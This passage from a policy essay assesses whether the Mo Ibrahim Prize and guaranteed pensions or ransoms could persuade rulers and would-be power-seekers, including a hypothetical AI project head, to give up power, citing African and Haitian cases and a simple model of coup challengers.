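Candidates for the Ibrahim Prize must have won a democratic election, served the term their constitution allows, left office within the previous three years and shown exceptional leadership (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2020). An independent committee decides, and it can choose nobody. By March 2024, six leaders had won the regular prize: Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique (2007), Festus Mogae of Botswana (2008), Pedro Pires of Cape Verde (2011), Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia (2014), Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia (2017) and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger (2020) (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2024). Nelson Mandela received an honorary award in 2007. The foundation then announced that 2024 had no winner, which made twelve years out of eighteen without one (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2025).

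No published study seems to have measured whether the Ibrahim Prize changes what leaders do. In *Beyond Term Limits*, the legal scholar Gebeye (2021) thinks the money and prestige could make it easier to step down but says nobody knows how they affect leaders' decisions. Chissano left office in 2005, before the prize existed, so it can't have influenced him. The political economist Chris Blattman doubts that it influenced Mogae and calls it "a golden handshake for the good ones". Ibrahim, who had an obvious reason to believe in his own prize, insisted that it had an effect even in years without a winner, because serving presidents were taking an interest in it (New Statesman, 2013).

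Trends in African politics don't show whether the Ibrahim prize persuades presidents to leave office. Africa Is Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) counts 47 changes to presidential term limits in 28 countries between 2000 and 2018, and reports that the number of African countries rated "Not Free" rose from 14 in 2006 to 20 in 2021. But six of the ten outright removals of term limits that it lists happened before Ibrahim launched the prize. The article also blames the global financial crisis and the war on terrorism for democracy's decline, and nobody knows how many more presidents would have stayed on without the prize. A student paper, *Mo Ibrahim Recipients, Governance, and the IIAG*, compared three winners' countries on the foundation's governance index and found average ranks of 2.3, 2.8 and 19.6. These ranks show that the committee doesn't simply follow the index,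 but they don't measure the prize's effect on leaders' incentives.

Analysts also disagree about the prize. In *16 years of the Ibrahim prize* (Idris, 2023), Idayat Hassan of the Centre for Democracy and Development says it encourages serving leaders, while the political scientist Chris Kwaja calls it "an elitist venture". Both think one prize can't do much alone.

The $5 million prize probably has only a small effect on bad rulers, many of whom can make far more in office. Winning is also uncertain, so a president who thought he had a one-in-ten chance should value the prize at about $500,000, even if he cared only about money. Blattman adds that some autocrats have a vision of their country with themselves at its head, some hate or fear their likely successors, and some have cronies who won't let them go. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, ridiculed the prize.

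The prize is only for exceptional leaders, which creates another difficulty. Ibrahim told journalists that it "is not a pension for anybody who retires" and that winners must have no blood on their hands. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan professor at Harvard, told Newsweek that the prize doesn't solve the problem of leaders who stay too long, since bad ones won't leave for a prize and people may want good ones to stay. The same condition prevents anyone from winning by frightening the committee. A payment that avoids rewarding threats may therefore have little appeal for the most dangerous people.

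Rewarding a president also does nothing about the people around him. When Issoufou stepped down in 2021, Niger had its first peaceful handover between elected presidents, but soldiers overthrew his successor two years later.

### Offers made in advance and ransoms

A payment could reward restraint more reliably if it went to everyone who met a simple condition. An opinion article from May 2026 on allAfrica proposes guaranteeing all former presidents a generous pension, protection, healthcare and an official residence. It argues that this is cheaper than the instability caused by rulers who are afraid to leave. The offer would be the same for a tinpot dictator and a totalitarian one, so neither would gain by posing as the other. The Kenyan case suggests it would work better on presidents who fear poverty or prosecution than on those who miss being in charge.

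Universal benefit-sharing would also guarantee shares to people who have never held power. On the curve used throughout, an equal share of one ten-billionth leaves a satiable person half satisfied. If anyone who attempted a coup lost that share, an attempt worth 0.70 would be only 0.20 better than staying peaceful. In the model above, the number of challengers would fall from 100 to 29, whereas ransoms of ten galaxies without universal shares would raise it to 137.

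The lower number depends on everyone believing that the government won't also give ransoms to people who threaten it. If people expected it to give in, those with equal shares could still gain 0.46 by becoming a threat, and there would be 66 challengers. A promise to refuse is hard to make believable, because once the project head has a 70 percent chance of taking over, giving up ten galaxies looks like a very small loss, whatever the government said the year before. Several European governments that publicly refused to pay ransoms to al-Qaeda's allies in the Sahara reportedly paid them anyway.

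Keeping a ransom secret might avoid encouraging others, but it would make the promise harder to believe, because guarantors and courts can't enforce a deal they don't know about. Encouraging others may matter less if the government secures all the strongest AI systems after the deal, because nobody could then copy the person who was paid. But such a payment would most tempt people racing to become dangerous before the government does this.

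Haiti is an example of paying off one power-holder and then making it harder for the next to demand the same. General Raoul Cédras, who had led a coup in 1991, agreed to step down in September 1994, when American planes were already carrying paratroopers towards the country. The United States helped him move to Panama and rented his houses. The Globalist would offer such payoffs only to rulers who are merely corrupt, and notes that this would have excluded Cédras, whose regime had killed thousands. Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the president he had overthrown, returned that October and disbanded the army the following year, which left later generals without troops to bargain with. Former soldiers still joined the rebellion that drove Aristide out in 2004.
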